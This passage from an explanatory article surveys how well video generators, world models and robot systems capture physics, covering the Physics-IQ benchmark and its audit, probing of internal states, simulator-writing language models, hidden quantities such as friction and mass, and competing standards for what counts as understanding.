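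The score combines four comparisons with the real film, covering where things move, when they move, how much they move, and how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means the generated clip resembles the film as closely as a second recording of the same experiment does. The best of eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's original Sora came last with 10.0, although its clips looked the most real. Shown a real clip and a Sora clip, Gemini 1.5 Pro identified the generated one only 55.6% of the time, close to guessing. In a clip from another company's generator, each frame looks fine, but when somebody lowers a burning match into a glass of water, a candle appears from nowhere and catches light.

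The Physics-IQ score measures more than physics. Sora lost points for cutting to new camera angles. VideoPoet scored 20.3 when it received one picture and 29.5 when it received several, because a still picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the test and found unclear descriptions for 69 of its 198 scored clips and irrelevant movement in the reference film for 59. Some of the descriptions were wrong, and others left out facts that nobody could have guessed. The team rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the scoring formula.

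The audit also shows that such scores can be unstable. With the original test and descriptions, a single run of OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, but the same product averaged 12.7 in April 2026. New descriptions that asked for a fixed camera roughly doubled the April score, so much of the difference was probably due to camera movement rather than physics. On the revised test, six generators scored between 25.3 and 34.8, with xAI's Grok video model first.

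Scores have risen quickly since then, but the formula has changed, so the new numbers are not comparable with the original 29.5. *K2V* (2026) reports 51.1 for FLUX 3 and 50.0 for Odyssey 3 Pro on the revised test in November. The K2V system scored 55.0. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) instead checks whether measured quantities in a generated clip obey the relevant physical relationships, so it doesn't need a matching film. The best of eight generators scored 57.76 out of 100, with large differences between areas of physics.

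K2V got its score by combining a planner, which decides what the scene should look like at certain moments, with the generator Wan2.2, which fills in the motion between them. Wan2.2 alone scored 32.2 in Rädsch and colleagues' tests, though possibly in a different model size. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) raised the same generator's score on the original Physics-IQ from 38.3% to 44.9% by supplying the event step by step. In both cases some of the physics comes from outside the generator. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same concern about video generators in general. When a generated apple falls, the generator may have worked out that it should fall or may only have followed the text prompt.

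### Information that the output doesn't show

A video generator may encode more physical information than its clips show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in the internal states of three generators. A generator has internal states for the clips it makes but not for a real film, so they ran the denoising process backwards, from a film to the noise that would have produced it, and recorded the network's states along the way.

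They then trained linear probes on those states to label single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel as possible or impossible. The probes were right 81% of the time on average for the smallest generator, a version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, and 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed images the generator takes as input did no better than guessing, so the network must have built up the information itself. On the more realistic IntPhys 2, every model's accuracy fell to between about 55% and 68%.

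The researchers also used Kang and colleagues' clips of falling balls. A linear formula could recover the ball's starting position almost exactly from the internal states of all three generators, and its launch speed nearly as well. But both are visible in the clip, so this shows only that the networks track the ball. Kang and colleagues' models may well have encoded the speed of the slow balls too, and still generated fast ones.

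To find out which layers matter, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of layers at a time while Wan generated a clip, then used the probes to measure how implausible the clip had become. Noise in the early blocks had the largest effect, although the probes worked best on the middle ones. Noise in an early block disturbs everything that follows, so the clip could have looked odd for reasons that have little to do with physics. The erasure test on Fast-WAM was more specific because it removed only the predictive information. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational and say that a successful probe doesn't mean that a model explicitly represents physical laws.

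If the model has the information but doesn't use it in its output, better training or a better connection might fix that, as RelayWAM's extra module did for actions. The evidence for this in video generators is still limited.

### Writing a simulator for the scene

Another reply to the critics is that a system needn't hold the laws of physics in its weights if it can write them down. *VisPhyWorld* (Liang, Ku and colleagues, 2026) gave language models two frames from a simulated clip, usually with a list of the objects in it, and asked for a program that would recreate the scene and simulate what happens next. The test has 209 scenes of objects sliding, toppling and colliding. A program that runs expresses a definite physical hypothesis, which anyone can inspect and change.

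The programs produced a valid video in 97.7% of runs, and people rated the best ones highly. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.67 out of 5 when it wrote for a graphics library connected to a physics engine, compared with 1.83 for Stable Video Diffusion, an older video generator. The models described the scenes well but were poor at estimating physical quantities and often got the motion wrong. When they wrote for drawing tools without a physics engine, objects passed through each other or failed to move, so the physics came largely from the engine. Liang and colleagues' automatic measure of motion error may be unreliable, because the entry with the smallest error was among those that people liked least.

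Two pictures are not enough to predict where the box will stop. Suppose the box slides 0.3 m between two pictures taken 0.3 seconds apart. On the ordinary floor, it must have started at 1.44 m/s and will slide 0.35 m in all. On the waxed floor, it must have started at 1.15 m/s and will slide 0.67 m. Both programs would reproduce the two pictures exactly. A third picture would distinguish the two cases, because it would show how quickly the box is slowing down.

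The language models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones can work in a loop. In *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a coding agent watches a video, writes a program to reproduce the scene, runs it, compares the result with the video and tries again. The benchmark scores appearance and physics separately, because a program could match the video by moving each object along the path it saw. A program has an advantage over generated video because someone can change the friction and run it again. For a robot, the weak points are the time this process takes and the quality of the program's numerical inputs.

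### Making unfamiliar cases familiar

The most optimistic reply is that the critics are right about interpolation, but that it won't matter because enough varied data will leave few situations outside the training range. Good evidence supports part of this. The share of implausible clips from Kang and colleagues' models fell from 67% to 10% as the number of combinations rose, and OpenAI's robot hand improved at every stage as the simulated variation widened. The MonoRace drone's builders varied their simulator so widely that the drone's training may have covered forces nobody had modelled.

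Training can't easily cover every situation because so many things can vary. Suppose that 20 independent quantities matter to a household robot, including friction, weight, stiffness, lighting and camera angle, and that its training covers 95% of the values it will meet for each. Then only about 36% of situations fall within the training range for all 20. Kang and colleagues make a similar point about robotics, where the relevant quantities vary continuously and in an enormous number of combinations. Some unfamiliar values are harmless. An unusual wall colour doesn't change how an object moves when pushed, so it shouldn't affect the prediction unless the network has learned to rely on colour first, as Kang and colleagues' network did.

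Companies don't have to collect every combination either, because the models in these experiments could recombine movements from their training data. One model was trained on examples of a square sliding while a ball stayed still, and of a ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still, and it correctly generated both movements at once. The data does have to cover the full range of conditions, including the extremes. This is feasible for floors, because friction coefficients have fairly natural limits and a builder can train a model on surfaces from ice to rubber. It is harder for accidents, which are rare on film, and for kinds of behaviour nobody thought to include, as with the oily floor.

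### What a camera can't show

Some failures in unfamiliar situations come from missing information rather than poor learning. If the ordinary floor and the waxed one look the same, even a physicist could not tell from a picture which one the box is on. A robot that must slide the box to a mark can therefore succeed on its first attempt at most half the time, and that attempt mostly measures luck. The second attempt is better for comparing robots, because the first slide shows which floor the box is on.

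Video of the slide would be enough to find the friction, but not the mass. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video world models by Wu, Luo and colleagues, describes video in general as a partial and lossy record of a world whose physical states, and the actions taken in it, often go unobserved. Sometimes detail is missing only because the resolution is too low. In Kang and colleagues' clips, it was often impossible to tell by eye whether a ball was just small enough to pass through a gap, and the models produced believable clips in which the ball behaved wrongly.

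Combining force readings with film lets a robot work out the box's mass, which it can't learn from film alone. Suppose the robot pushes the box along at a steady speed and its wrist sensor reads 1.96 newtons. The push exactly balances friction, which equals μmg, so the box could weigh 2 kg on the waxed floor or 0.67 kg on the ordinary one. When the robot lets go, the camera shows the box slowing down at 0.98 m/s² in the first case and at 2.94 m/s² in the second. Dividing the force by that rate gives the mass, and from the mass the robot can calculate the force needed to lift the box, which is 19.6 newtons in the first case and 6.5 newtons in the second.

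A robot can tell a glass cup from a thin plastic one by squeezing it. Stiffness is the ratio of the squeezing force to the size of the dent, so the robot has to feel the force and see or feel the dent. It can tell that a box has all its weight at one end by pushing the box in the middle, which makes it turn.

None of this proves that a robot needs special touch sensors. The four-legged robot in *RMA* did without them, because the gap between commanded and actual leg movements is an indirect measure of force. Such indirect signals are probably too coarse for gripping a slippery object or a thin cup, and motors with heavy gearing hide small forces. The case for recording touch is strongest in these situations. The web can't supply touch data, so a need for it would weaken the advantage of models pretrained on video.

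Friction and weight are hidden from a robot until it handles an object, so a fair test that varied them would need to let the robot handle the object first or score several attempts in a row. Otherwise it would penalise robots for not knowing something that nobody could know in advance. LIBERO-Plus does not vary friction or weight. The humanoid benchmark for language models does score repeated attempts, by allowing practice.

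### Four standards for understanding

Researchers who disagree about whether these systems understand physics often agree about the results but differ over what would count as understanding. They use at least four standards, and a system can meet some and fail others.

Success on new cases is the easiest sign of understanding to measure. Kang and colleagues' tests and Physics-IQ both use this standard, and Physics-IQ uses odd scenes so that copying would not be enough. Results depend on what "new" means. The simulated-ball models succeeded on new combinations but failed at new speeds, and the drone coped with forces its simulator had not modelled exactly. People also have a mixed record. Kang and colleagues write that a human who has learned a physical law can easily extrapolate, but they didn't test any humans. In the block-tower and curved-tube experiments, many people got fairly simple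 cases wrong. Physics-IQ has no human score, and its 100 represents a second recording. Rädsch and colleagues' rule for writing descriptions is that a person could predict each outcome with high confidence from the picture and the text, but this rule is not a measurement of human performance.

Answering questions about interventions is a more demanding standard, which a system meets if it can correctly predict what would happen when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Motamed and colleagues describe a dispute about whether watching is enough to learn this. One side argues that nobody can predict the next frame of a film without learning how objects move. The other replies that a passive watcher can't separate causes from coincidences, whereas a child with a toy can. The blue ball that turned into a square is a clear failure by this standard, because the network treated a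 coincidence between colour and shape as a rule about objects. Yu and colleagues' forward model came much closer to meeting the standard once it had trained on varied actions. A simulator program meets it almost by construction, if its numbers are right. Most adults would meet it for everyday objects, since they know that painting a ball doesn't change its shape.

On the strictest view, understanding requires a compact law inside the system. Vafa and colleagues' network failed this test, as nearly all people would. Kang and colleagues point out that scientists took centuries to formulate Newton's laws, although children handle falling objects well. A robot may not benefit from having the law in textbook form. In *RMA*, explicit estimates of friction, mass and the other quantities gave worse results than eight numbers with no stated meaning. A compact law does, however, extend to some unfamiliar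 conditions. The square-root rule works at a friction coefficient of 0.05 without any practice there, but it fails on an oily floor, where a different law holds.

The last standard for understanding is a human-like mechanism. It is hard to apply to machines because psychologists still disagree about how much people rely on simulation and how much on rules. Similar scores are weak evidence of a similar mechanism, since V-JEPA did better than people on the original IntPhys but scored near chance on its successor, which people found easy. The standard has no bearing on whether a robot gets the box to stop at the mark, but it matters to anyone supervising the robot, because people can anticipate mistakes that resemble their own.

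The intervention standard is the most useful one for a robot, because choosing an action means asking what would follow from each option. It also applies however a system gets its answers, so a planner, a VLA and a language model with a physics engine can all take the same test. With the sliding box, an examiner could prepare several floors that look alike, including one more slippery than any in training, allow each robot one nudge, and then ask for slides of different lengths. A robot that copies the nearest training case would fail on the most slippery floor, and one that had memorised a single distance would fail when the examiner changed the target. A robot that used the square-root rule would pass both parts.
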